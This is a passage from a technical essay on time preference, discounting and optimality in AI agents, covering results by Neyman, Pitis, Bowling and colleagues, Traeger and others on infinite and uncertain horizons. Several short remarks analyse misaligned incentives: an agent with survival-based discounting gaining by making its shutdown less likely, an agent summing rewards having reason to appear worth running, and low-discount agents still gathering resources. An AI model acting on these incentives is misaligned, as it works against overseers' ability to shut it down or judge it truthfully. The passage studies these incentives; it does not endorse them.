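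Two valuations are close if they give nearly the same weight to each period. An agent with γ = 0.999 gives no period more than 0.1% of the total weight, so it is close to a patient valuation, which gives no weight to any single period. Neyman proves that in any finite decision process, for any valuation and any margin of error, some policy comes within that margin of the best result under every sufficiently close valuation. The same policy can therefore be nearly optimal for an agent that cares only about the long run, one that discounts very slightly, and one that averages its rewards over a long but finite future.

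Neyman gives an example of why near-optimality can be a better guide than exact optimality. The agent can either take 1 unit in every period forever, or choose a number k and receive 2 units in the first period and in each of the first k even-numbered periods, and nothing in any other period. For any discounter, some large k does slightly better than the steady stream. But if the agent gives no single period more than 1% of the weight, the improvement is at most 0.02. Any fixed k also becomes nearly worthless to a sufficiently patient agent, so the steady stream is the safer choice.

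The drawback of this robustness is that a patient valuation ignores one-off rewards. It gives no weight to the reward c from B in Jonsson's example, so A and B are equally good by this standard. Average overtaking is still needed to choose between policies with the same long-run average.

### Infinitely many states and unbounded rewards

Rewards in a finite process are bounded because there are only finitely many combinations of state and action. The growing prizes that can keep a patient agent waiting forever require infinitely many states, one for each size the prize can reach. Blackwell's theorem doesn't always hold for processes with infinitely many states. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, point to counterexamples with countably many states, where Blackwell-optimal policies may not exist unless the process mixes well enough.

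The case for average overtaking still partly holds in these settings. Jonsson proves that if a policy is optimal by average overtaking in an infinite process, it is also optimal under every ranking that satisfies Pareto, the axiom about adding streams, and a more general compensation principle. The result allows unbounded rewards but does not guarantee that such a policy exists.

An actual AI has a fixed amount of memory, so if it also has finitely many possible observations, it can follow only finitely many deterministic policies, even in an environment with infinitely many states. Average overtaking is transitive, so at least one of these policies has no strictly better alternative among them. But such a policy can still require a very long wait. Suppose the agent can take a prize worth n at step n and has to keep count itself. With 40 bits of memory it can count to about a trillion, and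 its best policy is to wait roughly a trillion steps.

This is the most serious limit of the finite results for an agent in an open-ended world. An AI that could keep adding memory and finding larger rewards might have no best policy. Discounting would not reliably solve the problem, as in the doubling prize example. The finite results are a better guide if rewards have a maximum that the agent can reach, or if its options eventually stop expanding.

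### Policies that depend on the past

Jonsson's theorems about which rankings are possible cover only stationary policies. But in a process with one state and a choice between 0 and 1 unit at each step, an agent that remembers the past or consults a clock can produce any sequence of zeros and ones. These sequences include all the streams in Basu and Mitra's proof, so again no utility function satisfies both Pareto and anonymity.

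Average overtaking and the limit of discounting also fail to rank some of the streams. Jonsson and Voorneveld describe one that pays nothing from period k! up to period 2·k! for every whole number k, and 1 unit in all remaining periods. As γ approaches 1, the fair compensation for delaying this stream by one period keeps moving between 3/4 and 1 without converging, so the limit of discounting does not determine whether an undiscounted agent should accept 0.9 units for the delay.

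This matters little for the agent's choice. In the one-state process, the best policy is to take 1 unit every time, and using a clock doesn't improve on it. Using the past doesn't help in other finite processes either. For each γ below 1, some stationary policy does at least as well as every policy that depends on the past. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore does at least as well as all history-dependent policies when γ is close enough to 1, and it remains at least as good in the limit. Jonsson could not settle whether, when the agent may use its history, every ranking that satisfies the five axioms must still select policies that are optimal by average overtaking. That leaves open which undiscounted rankings are possible, but an undiscounted agent in a finite process does have a best policy.

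### Expected rewards and risk

Jonsson's framework compares policies only by their streams of expected rewards. It therefore ranks a policy that yields 1 or 4 units with equal probability above one that yields 2 units for certain, because the first has an expected reward of 2.5. Jonsson acknowledges that this is inappropriate for risk-averse agents.

Part of the difficulty disappears if rewards already measure utility and so reflect the agent's attitude to risk within each period. Risks that persist over time are harder to handle. For example, one policy might toss a coin once and then yield 1 unit per period forever or nothing forever, while another tosses a new coin in every period. Both have the expected stream (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, …), so average overtaking ranks them equally, but a cautious agent would probably prefer the second. Neyman proves a version of the robustness theorem for agents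 that value each possible stream and then take the expectation. Because their valuations are additive, these agents are also indifferent between the two policies.

Pitera and Stettner study agents that do care about such differences. Instead of the expected total reward S, their agents maximise

(1/λ) ln E[e^(λS)]

where a negative λ penalises uncertainty about the total. For a discounter of this kind, stakes that lie n steps ahead shrink by a factor of γⁿ, so it treats them as if its risk parameter were λγⁿ. It is cautious about the near future and almost risk-neutral about the distant future. Its best policy therefore usually changes over time, and Blackwell's argument, which compares finitely many stationary policies, no longer works.

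A weaker version of Blackwell's result still holds. For any step n, if γ is close enough to 1, the rule that the discounting agent uses at step n, followed forever, is optimal for the undiscounted, risk-sensitive long-run average. A risk-averse agent that does not discount can therefore also have an optimal stationary policy.

Pitera and Stettner assume for simplicity that every state has some chance of coming next, whatever the agent does, though they say weaker mixing conditions would suffice. Their assumption excludes irreversible events such as permanent shutdown. An agent in an open-ended world may face many such events, and its attitude to risk could then change its choices considerably. But caution about uncertain totals does not by itself give the agent a reason to want a sure reward earlier.

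## Axioms for choice under risk

The impatience theorems concern preferences over sure reward streams, but an AI agent rarely knows exactly what its actions will bring. Coherence arguments usually appeal to axioms for risky choice, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. If those axioms led to discounting when applied to outcomes spread over time, the inference to myopia would no longer depend on continuity over sure streams. Of the theorems on this question, one requires discounting in the long run, another allows any discount factor up to and including 1, and a third allows only 1. They differ mainly in how they treat an endless future and in whether the agent dislikes risk to its total utility.

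### Pitis's seven axioms

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, studies preferences between prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from then on, so it covers everything that might happen. Pitis avoids ranking single courses of events because it is unclear whether a near miss should count against the agent. The agent's preferences over prospects, and over lotteries between them, must satisfy seven axioms:

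1. **Asymmetry.** If the agent prefers p to q, it does not also prefer q to p.
2. **Negative transitivity.** If it does not prefer p to q, and does not prefer q to r, then it does not prefer p to r.
3. **Independence.** If it prefers p to q, it also prefers a chance of p to the same chance of q when the remaining probability brings the same r in both cases.
4. **Continuity.** If it prefers p to q and q to r, then some lottery between p and r is better than q, and some other lottery between them is worse.
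5. **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.** Two policies are equally good in a state if they lead to the same events with the same probabilities, whatever they prescribe for situations that never arise.
6. **Dynamic consistency.** The agent ranks plans for what follows an action in the same way before and after taking it.
7. **Horizon continuity.** If the agent follows policy Π for n steps and some other policy afterwards, the utility approaches that of following Π forever as n grows.

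The first four axioms hold exactly when the agent maximises the expected value of a utility function U. Two such functions that rank all lotteries in the same way can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Before the agent takes an action, U ranks the plans that begin with it. Afterwards, U ranks the same plans from the next state onwards. By dynamic consistency the two rankings agree, so the two sets of utilities differ only by a constant, R, and a positive factor, Γ:

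U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. In Koopmans's recursion, any increasing function could combine present and future utility. The axioms for risk make that function a straight line in future utility, but no axiom so far keeps Γ below 1.

### The source of long-run discounting

Horizon continuity is the axiom that brings in discounting. Take an agent with a single state and a constant discount factor γ, and let Ω be a policy it could switch to after n steps of Π. The recursion gives

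U(Π for n steps, then Ω) − U(Π) = γⁿ · (U(Ω) − U(Π)).

Horizon continuity requires the left side to shrink to zero, so γ must be below 1 if the two policies differ in utility. Pitis proves a general version for any finite number of states, assuming that the utilities of different policies vary enough from state to state (formally, that they span the whole space). In this version, the product of the discount factors along a path, averaged over the possible paths, must go to zero under any stationary policy. This result is the best support that theories of risky choice offer for the claim that coherent agents discount.

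Pitis describes horizon continuity as a mild version of impatience, and the other axioms do not imply it. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward satisfies the other six, with R = 0 and Γ = 1 everywhere, but violates horizon continuity. Earning 1 unit per step forever gives an average of one, while earning 1 unit per step for n steps and nothing afterwards gives an average of zero, however large n is. Horizon continuity excludes a separate concern for the long run, much as tail-insensitivity does for sure streams.

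The problem of indefinite postponement gives an agent some reason to want the axiom. If waiting forever for a prize is worth nothing, the axiom requires the value of taking the prize after n steps to approach zero as n grows, so the agent is not drawn into an endless wait. But a discount factor below 1 does not guarantee that the axiom holds. For example, an agent with γ = 0.99 violates it if the prize doubles at every step.

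Conversely, Pitis proves that some agents with γ = 1 satisfy all seven axioms in episodic tasks, which come to an end. If a game always finishes within 1,000 moves, two policies that agree on those moves have the same utility, so horizon continuity holds without discounting. This is compatible with the theorem about long-run discounting, because all policies are equally good once the game is over, so their utilities no longer vary in the way the theorem assumes. Whether an agent satisfies horizon continuity therefore depends on its environment as well as its patience.

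### Discount factors above 1 and mixed objectives

In some states Γ can even exceed 1. Pitis gives the example of a walker on a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path, who can jump down but cannot climb back up. Each time the walker tries to stay on the high path, there is an even chance of slipping to the middle one, from where the best plan is worth 80. Suppose the attempt has R = 25 and Γ = 1.2. The value U of always trying to stay on the high path then satisfies

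U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80),

which gives U = 182.5. If the walker never slipped, the total would be infinite. But the chance of still being on the high path halves at every step, so on average U counts for only 1.2 × ½ = 0.6 of its size one step later.

Larry Epstein's *Stationary cardinal utility and optimal growth under uncertainty* (1983) derives a similar recursion but limits the factor to at most 1. Pitis explains that this limit follows if utilities are bounded and the agent ranks every conceivable sequence of events. If Γ were above 1 for some action, repeatedly adding that action to the start of a sequence would make the utility grow without limit. Pitis argues that an agent need not rank impossible sequences, such as a chess game of the move e4 repeated forever. Even with the limit, the theorem allows γ = 1.

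Dynamic consistency can also make an agent with several objectives more patient. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that works or plays each day. A day of play brings 0.5 units, which the agent discounts with γ = 0.5, and a day of work brings 0.3 units, which it discounts with γ = 0.9. Working forever is worth 3 units, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work tomorrow. It reasons the same way every day, so it plays forever, which is worth only 1 unit.

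Pitis proves that agents cannot in general combine objectives with different discount factors consistently if their rewards depend only on the current state and action. The agent also has to keep track of the past. Suppose its discount factors are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. If it sticks to the weights it had on the first day, the weight of work relative to play grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 per day, or about 357-fold over ten days. The agent's choices come to reflect work, the more patient objective, almost exclusively.

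### Finite histories and γ = 1

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) ask when an agent's goals amount to maximising a sum of rewards. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton had proposed that they always do. The paper's agent ranks finite histories, which are records of what it observed and did over a finite number of steps, and lotteries between them. The paper adds a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. This axiom concerns the effect of adding one step to the start of a history.

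Suppose one history is worth 100 units and another is worth 10, and a coin toss determines which the agent gets. The agent must also choose which history to put an hour of queueing before, and the queueing has a value of −1. If γ = 1, its expected utility is (99 + 10)/2 = 54.5 with the queue before the better history and (100 + 9)/2 = 54.5 with the queue before the worse one. It is indifferent, because it has an even chance of queueing either way and does not mind which history the queue delays. If γ = 0.9, the two values are 49.5 and 54, so the agent prefers to delay the worse history.

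The general axiom adjusts the probabilities to offset this preference. Write t·h for the history h with step t in front of it. For any two histories h₁ and h₂, the agent must be indifferent between these lotteries:

- t·h₁ with probability 1/(1+γ), and h₂ with probability γ/(1+γ)
- t·h₂ with probability 1/(1+γ), and h₁ with probability γ/(1+γ)

In the example with γ = 0.9, each lottery is worth about 51.6 units. The axiom means that an extra step multiplies the difference in utility between any two histories by the same factor γ, which may depend on the step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when utility has the form

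u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

with γ(t) anywhere from 0 to 1 inclusive. The axiom makes an agent's discounting consistent but does not require it to discount.

They also show that the preferences corresponding to γ = 1 at every step are those that satisfy the four standard axioms and additivity, a condition from earlier work by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. Additivity requires that how strongly the agent prefers one continuation to another does not depend on what came before them. Since a thousand uneventful steps could come before them, delay cannot weaken the preference.

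The agent can be patient here because every finite history has a finite total reward. Pitis's prospects, by contrast, run forever, and each needs its own utility. Bowling and colleagues compare policies that run forever by looking at the first n steps of each. The agent finds one policy at least as good as another if, for all large enough n, its first n steps are at least as good in expectation. If γ = 1, a policy with a higher long-run average reward always ranks higher by this test.

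The drawback is that the agent cannot compare some policies, even though it can compare any two finite histories. In Jonsson's three-state process, for example, neither this test nor overtaking ranks actions A and B if c lies between 0 and 2. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the test as a natural way to define preferences between policies, but only one of several possible choices. Average overtaking, which does rank A and B, would be another.

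Related work supports the view that γ < 1 needs an assumption of its own. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts Bowling and colleagues' axiom to a fixed discount factor, and its version still allows the multiplier on utility to be 1. *Schedules and Prioritization* (2026) derives ordinary discounting for finite sequences of consequences, but it needs a separate axiom ruling out indifference to timing to put the discount factor below 1.

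Finite histories also matter for coherence arguments, because any actual exploitation happens within one. An agent with γ = 1 can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for these histories.

### How risk aversion can exclude time preference

Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, goes further and derives γ = 1. Traeger's agent has a finite planning horizon, satisfies the axioms of expected utility, is time-consistent, and ranks plans with certain outcomes by a discounted sum. These sums are all finite, so at this stage γ can be below, equal to or above 1. Three further conditions then restrict γ.

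**Intertemporal risk aversion** is a dislike of risk to total utility over time. Suppose someone is indifferent between two job contracts, each lasting two years. One offers a short vacation in each year, and the other offers a long vacation in the first year and none in the second. A lottery offers a 50% chance of a long vacation followed by a short one, and a 50% chance of a short vacation followed by none. If a long vacation is worth 10 units of utility, a short one 5 and none 0, and γ = 1, each contract brings 10 units in total, while the lottery brings either 15 or 5. Someone with intertemporal risk aversion prefers either contract to the lottery.

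**Risk stationarity** requires the agent to rank gambles over future plans the same way in every period. Because the horizon is finite, a plan that starts one period later is one period shorter. Traeger therefore adds the same outcome to the end of each plan being compared, whereas Koopmans's stationarity adds one to the beginning.

**Timing indifference** requires that the agent not care whether a coin toss that determines its future happens today or next year, if it can't use the result in the meantime. An agent that does care would give something up to learn the result earlier, or to delay learning it, even though the timing makes no difference to what it can do.

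To see why these conditions conflict with discounting, suppose the agent values a gamble over its total utility S at

−(1/ξ) ln E[e^(−ξS)],

where a positive ξ measures its aversion to risk. This is the formula that Pitera and Stettner use, with λ = −ξ. Let γ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.2, and let a coin determine whether the agent gets 0 or 10 units next period. If the coin falls next period, the gamble will be worth 2.83 units then, which is 1.42 units today. If the coin falls today, the agent faces a gamble between 0 and 5 units in present value, which it values at 1.90. Discounting has halved the stakes by the time the agent considers the risk, and smaller stakes worry it less. It would therefore pay up to 0.48 units to bring the coin toss forward, although it can do nothing with the result.

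An agent can avoid this payment in several ways:

| Agent | Value today if the coin falls next period | Value today if the coin falls today |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, ξ = 0.2 | 1.42 | 1.90 |
| γ = 0.5, ξ = 0.4 today and 0.2 next period | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| γ = 0.5, no intertemporal risk aversion | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| γ = 1, ξ = 0.2 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

An agent whose risk aversion halves each period, like Pitera and Stettner's risk-averse discounter with γ = 0.5, is indifferent to when the coin lands but violates risk stationarity. An agent can keep the same positive ξ in every period and still be indifferent to when the coin lands only if γ = 1.

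Traeger's theorem does not require the standard discounted expected utility maximiser to have γ = 1, because that agent has no intertemporal risk aversion. It averages its possible discounted totals, and the result is the same whether it discounts before or after the coin falls. It can still be risk-averse about consumption within a period, since a second apple may add less utility than the first, but it is indifferent between the job contracts and the lottery. The same is true of an AI that maximises the expected discounted sum of its rewards, so the theorem does not show that every coherent agent has γ = 1.

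Traeger considers intertemporal risk neutrality a fragile way to avoid the conflict, because any amount of intertemporal risk aversion restores it. Economists often use a finance model in which investors care when uncertainty resolves, which allows them to be both impatient and averse to intertemporal risk. Traeger objects that it is irrational for such investors to pay for useless information. This objection resembles a coherence argument, but it doesn't favour γ < 1, because the agent with γ = 1 doesn't pay for useless information either.

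An agent of the kind Traeger recommends can still appear to discount the future. With ξ = 0.2, an even chance of 4 or 6 units is worth 4.90, while an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth only 2.83, although both average 5. If risks in different periods are independent and grow with delay, the agent gives later expected utility less and less weight. Unlike pure time preference, this effect weakens when the agent learns more about the future or makes it safer. Traeger applies this to climate policy, where cutting emissions has extra value because it makes the future less uncertain.

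In theorems about endless streams, discounting and attitudes to risk can depend closely on each other. Bastianello and Faro (2020), in *Time discounting under uncertainty*, discuss a firm that can invest in solar power, which pays 10 units if the Democrats win an election, or in carbon, which pays 10 if the Republicans win. If both parties are equally likely to win, the firm may be indifferent. Now suppose both payments come a year later, and in the meantime the firm gets a tax cut worth 7 units if the Republicans win. A cautious manager might now prefer solar, because the firm would then receive something whoever wins. But stationarity, when it applies to uncertain streams, requires the manager to remain indifferent. Bastianello and Faro show that this strong form of stationarity characterises discounted expected utility, which rules out a preference for such hedging. The discount factor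 in their theorem is below 1, but the theorem assumes endless streams and a continuity axiom that uses the product topology.

In 2013 the operations researcher Matthew Sobel derived discounting from axioms on risky streams and found that they also implied risk neutrality. Sobel (2024) attributes the risk neutrality to an additional condition, the converse of the key axiom. Without that condition, an agent can discount and still be risk-averse about its discounted total. If such an agent uses Traeger's exponential formula, its risk aversion falls from one period to the next, as in the second row of the table.

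### Why optimal behaviour does not reveal a discount factor

Even if an agent's preferences do fix its discount factor, its choices may not reveal it. Pitis proves that for every γ from 0 up to but not including 1, some reward function makes the agent's best policy optimal with that γ. Let U* be the utility the agent can achieve if it acts optimally from then on. The reward function is

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ · E[U*(s′)].

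If we add back the discounted value of the next state, we get U*(s, a) again, so every action keeps its optimal value and the best action stays the same.

For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can spend its money, which brings 4 units, or invest it, which brings nothing now and 10 units one step later. Investing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 units, so the agent invests. The formula gives the following rewards for other discount factors:

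| γ | Reward for spending | Reward for investing | Reward for collecting | Value of investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 4 | −0.9 | 10 | 9 |

The agent invests in every case. With γ = 0, it gives no weight to the 10 units it will collect later, but investing itself now earns 9 units immediately. Its behaviour is far-sighted because whoever set the rewards had already worked out what investing leads to. An overseer's forecasts can have the same effect in training that rewards single steps.

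This weakens the inference that agents that discount future rewards are harmless. If the best policy is to gather resources for use a million steps later, some reward function leads an agent with a discount factor of zero (γ = 0) to gather them. A low discount factor limits an agent's pursuit of long-run goals only if its rewards do not already reflect the long-run consequences of its actions.

The equivalence holds for optimal choices in a given environment, but it can fail when the environment changes or when inferior plans are compared. If the investment starts to return only 3 units, the original agent spends, because 0.9 × 3 is less than 4. The agent with γ = 0 keeps investing as long as that action still brings 9 units. Preferences between inferior plans can also differ. In the version of Pitis's cliff example without slipping, staying on the high path forever is worth 50 and staying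 on the middle path forever is worth 0. The reward function that reproduces the best policy with γ = 0.9 assigns them −30 and −20, which reverses their order.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, faces the same ambiguity. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), an observer who knows the optimal policy perfectly still cannot determine the rewards. The observer can recover them, up to a constant, given the optimal policies under two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) extend the problem to agents that discount non-exponentially, such as hyperbolic discounters. They find that an observer generally cannot learn enough about the rewards to identify the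 correct optimal policy.

Comparing several agents can help an observer infer their rewards and discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. For example, clinicians who take patients off treatment faster may be giving more weight to immediate changes in their patients' condition. In many applications, an observer can identify both the shared rewards and each expert's discount factor. With a single AI system, an observer who doesn't know the rewards would have to see how its choices change when delays, payoffs or the environment change.

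## Finite and uncertain horizons

The theorems that exclude γ = 1 concern infinite futures. Traeger, who derived γ = 1 for agents with a finite planning horizon, notes that Koopmans's positive discount rate depends crucially on an infinite horizon. Any AI we know how to build will probably run for a limited time. But the AI and its designers may not know how long, and the AI may not be able to rule out an infinite future.

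### A known last period

Suppose the future has T periods, where T is fixed but may be as large as we like. Number the periods from 1, and let the agent rank streams by their plain sum:

S = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T

No ranking of all infinite streams has all four of the following properties, but this ranking of finite streams does:

- It is real-valued, because finitely many finite numbers have a finite sum.
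- It is continuous, because changing every reward by at most ε changes S by at most Tε.
- It satisfies Pareto, because raising one reward and lowering none raises S.
- It satisfies anonymity, because the order of addition makes no difference.

The proofs of impatience fail when the horizon is finite. Basu and Mitra's proof assigns a different stream of zeros and ones to every real number between 0 and 1, but only 2ᵀ such streams exist over T periods. The argument from Koopmans's postulates uses two endless streams of alternating good and bad periods, each of which is the other with one period added at the front. Two finite streams cannot be related in this way, and (good, bad, good, bad) has the same undiscounted sum as (bad, good, bad, good).

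An agent can still discount when its future is finite. For example, an agent that applies γ = 0.9 over T periods keeps every property on the list except anonymity. But the axioms no longer force an agent to discount, so anyone who expects it to do so needs another reason.

### An end at an unknown date

Now let the number of periods, N, be uncertain. If the rewards themselves do not depend on when the end comes, the agent's expected total is

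P(N ≥ 1)·x₁ + P(N ≥ 2)·x₂ + P(N ≥ 3)·x₃ + …

because it collects the reward for period t only if the future lasts that long. The probabilities in this formula add up to the expected length of the future. If that length is finite and rewards are bounded, the expected total is finite too, even if there is no limit on how long the future might last.

A constant chance that the process ends after each period has the same effect as discounting, as in Saklakov's model of an AI that humans may shut down. If that chance is 1%, the agent weighs rewards as if the future were certain and its discount factor γ were 0.99. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) proves this equivalence and traces it to work by Cyrus Derman in 1970. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) applies the same reasoning to people who face a constant risk m of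 dying and a constant risk M of human extinction. A selfish person with no pure time preference multiplies utility t periods ahead by (1−m)ᵗ(1−M)ᵗ.

Ribera Borrell and colleagues note that the equivalence holds only in expectation. If each period yields one unit of reward, the discounter's total is always worth 100 units. The agent with an uncertain end also expects 100 units, but it has a 50% chance of stopping within 69 periods and about a 1% chance of lasting beyond 458. A risk-averse agent would care about this difference.

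An agent that discounts only because it may not survive can gain by making survival more likely, while a pure discounter in a safe world has no comparable gain available. If the first agent cuts its chance of ending from 1% to 0.1% per period, its expected length rises from 100 periods to 1,000, so it would sacrifice up to 900 units for that reduction. The incentive is weaker when the danger is great, since a cut from 50% to 49% adds only about 0.04 periods. Growiec and Prettner describe a similar paradox, in which a greater threat of extinction leaves people with less incentive to prevent it.

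In their model, a family that values its descendants' consumption can offset individual deaths through births, but not extinction. By analogy, an AI whose copies or successors would pursue its goals need not discount for the risk that one copy stops running. It would discount only for events that stop them all.

Hutter points out that we often don't know an AI system's lifetime in advance, because how long people are willing to run it depends on how well it performs. An agent that sums its rewards therefore has a reason to appear worth running.

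### When the expected length is infinite

A future can be certain to end and still have an infinite expected length. Suppose the chance of lasting at least t periods is 1/t. This chance falls to zero, so the future almost surely ends. But the expected length is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which grows without limit. It grows slowly, reaching about 14 after a million periods and 28 after a trillion. With these probabilities, receiving 1 unit per period until the end and receiving 2 units per period until the end both have infinite expected totals, so comparing totals no longer shows that the second is better.

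These probabilities can arise from ordinary ignorance. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on a 1998 result by Sozou about agents that do not know how dangerous their environment is. A known, constant danger leads to exponential discounting. If the agent's beliefs about the danger instead follow an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of surviving for a time t is 1/(1+kt). When k = 1, the agent treats every per-period survival probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and its chance of reaching period t, counting from period 1, is exactly 1/t.

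The infinite expectation comes entirely from survival probabilities very close to 1. If the agent is sure that the chance of ending is at least 0.1% per period, and spreads its beliefs evenly over the remaining possibilities, it expects to last only about 7 periods. With a minimum of one in a trillion, it expects to last about 28.

An exploiter could charge the hyperbolic discounter, whose weights are 1/(1+t), for switching back and forth. An agent with the same weights need not be exploitable if they come from an unknown danger, since it learns from its survival. After n periods, its chance of lasting another t periods is n/(n+t). The remaining dates keep the same relative weights, which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, many people prefer $1 million today to $1.1 million tomorrow, but $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million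 in 365. An agent that updates on its own survival can have both preferences without changing its mind, because by day 365 it has good evidence that one more day is safe.

Such an agent becomes more patient as it ages. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a version of this for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI's predicted probabilities can sum to less than one, and the paper interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die. As long as AIXI survives, this estimate tends to zero, whatever the true danger. An agent of this kind would therefore stop discounting for risk even if it had survived only by luck.

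Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider ignorance about what comes next just as natural an interpretation of the missing probability as death. If the lowest possible reward is zero, an agent that assumes the worst about whatever it cannot predict values a discounted sum of rewards exactly as if it expected to die. Weights that seem to reflect an expectation of death may therefore reflect only caution about what the agent cannot predict.

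### Fixed deadlines and moving windows

An agent can also have a finite horizon because its objective gives no weight to rewards beyond some point, even though the world continues. A cutoff at a fixed date is time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's condition, but a window that moves forward with the agent is not. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed lifetime to keep its agents consistent, and assumes that they retire when that lifetime ends.

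People easily confuse the two kinds of cutoff, as a discussion under an essay on AI risk shows. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (Krueger, 2019) examines the idea that AI systems become more rational as they become more capable. The essay's main argument against this idea is that rationality is largely a design choice, since developers can, for instance, make agents myopic. In the comments, Krueger suggested that an AI with a horizon of a million years might pursue its goals extremely competently and still be irrational, because its preferences could be inconsistent over time.

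Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that a superintelligent system of this kind sounded rational and competent. Krueger then asked about a horizon of a hundred-millionth of a second. Shah thought even this agent would be rational but have strange preferences. People have goals with deadlines too, such as eating ice cream within the next half hour or being the youngest person to achieve something.

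The disagreement narrowed when Krueger mentioned that versions of AIXI with finite horizons have inconsistent preferences. Shah had been imagining an agent that cares about the next five seconds and, two seconds later, cares only about the remaining three. Krueger meant an agent that, after those two seconds, cares about the next five, up to the seventh second. Shah agreed that Krueger's agent has inconsistent preferences and seems less rational and less competent at pursuing goals.

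The practical effect of this inconsistency depends on the length of the window. If the window spans a million years, the inconsistency affects only choices that involve its far edge, and the agent could carry out plans lasting centuries without changing its mind.

Krueger also objected that an agent never has direct access to the current time and has to infer it from its observations. Shah answered that this is true of any fact an agent cares about, such as whether someone has won a medal. But errors about time could matter, because an agent that restarts without a reliable clock might start counting its period again after each restart, which would turn a fixed deadline into a moving window.

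### Credence in an endless future

A defender of the impatience theorems can object that nobody knows the future is finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) note in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that, on some versions of the standard cosmological model, the universe lasts forever after heat death, and random fluctuations can still produce life. A reasonable agent should probably give this some credence, and even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite total makes the expected total infinite.

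This could affect an undiscounted agent in two ways. If every option has an infinite or undefined expected total, the agent has no basis for choosing. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) describes a similar threat of paralysis for moral theories that add up value. If the agent can still compare its options, the endless future dominates every comparison. Suppose the future lasts 1,000 periods, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it never ends. The agent can gain 1 unit per period for 1,000 periods, or 0.001 units per period for as long as the future lasts. The second option will almost certainly yield 1 unit in total, compared with 1,000 for the first, but its expected value has no limit, so the agent takes it. Philosophers call this fanaticism.

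Paralysis has a remedy that doesn't involve discounting. Tarsney and Wilkinson recommend comparing two outcomes by adding up the differences between them, place by place. For instance:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Second outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so the first outcome is better. They extend the rule to uncertain outcomes by weighting differences by their probabilities, and report that almost every proposal for comparing infinite worlds agrees with the basic rule. An agent that can affect only a finite part of an endless future can therefore ignore the rest. They think this is approximately our own situation.

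The rule doesn't prevent fanaticism when an action might have endless effects. But if credence in an endless future does dominate an undiscounted agent's choices, the agent will be extremely far-sighted. Tarsney and Wilkinson observe that any infinite effects of our actions almost certainly lie in the far future, so taking them seriously tends to strengthen the case for prioritizing the long term.

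A defender of the theorems could answer that such an agent is so badly behaved that its designers, or the agent itself, would adopt discounting. Bounding the utility function would also solve the problem. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and has a computable utility function with no upper limit. Some of these environments offer payoffs that grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the agent's expected utility is infinite or undefined. De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be to bound the utility function.

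Discounting keeps a sum of bounded rewards bounded, but so does ending the sum at a fixed date. An agent could also maximise the expected value of S/(S+1000), where S is its undiscounted total of non-negative rewards. This value rises with every extra reward while S is finite, ignores the order of rewards and never exceeds 1. If S would be infinite in an endless future whatever the agent did, that possibility would add the same amount to the value of every option, so the agent would choose by what happens if the future is finite.

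Discounting does not solve the problem if rewards are unbounded. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson discusses the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the payoff is 2ⁿ/n for odd n and −2ⁿ/n for even n. The expected value is the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which can add up to any number, depending on the order of its terms. All the tosses and the payoff could take place within one period, so the discount factor makes no difference. Wilkinson proposes extending expected value theory to rank such gambles while remaining impartial between times.

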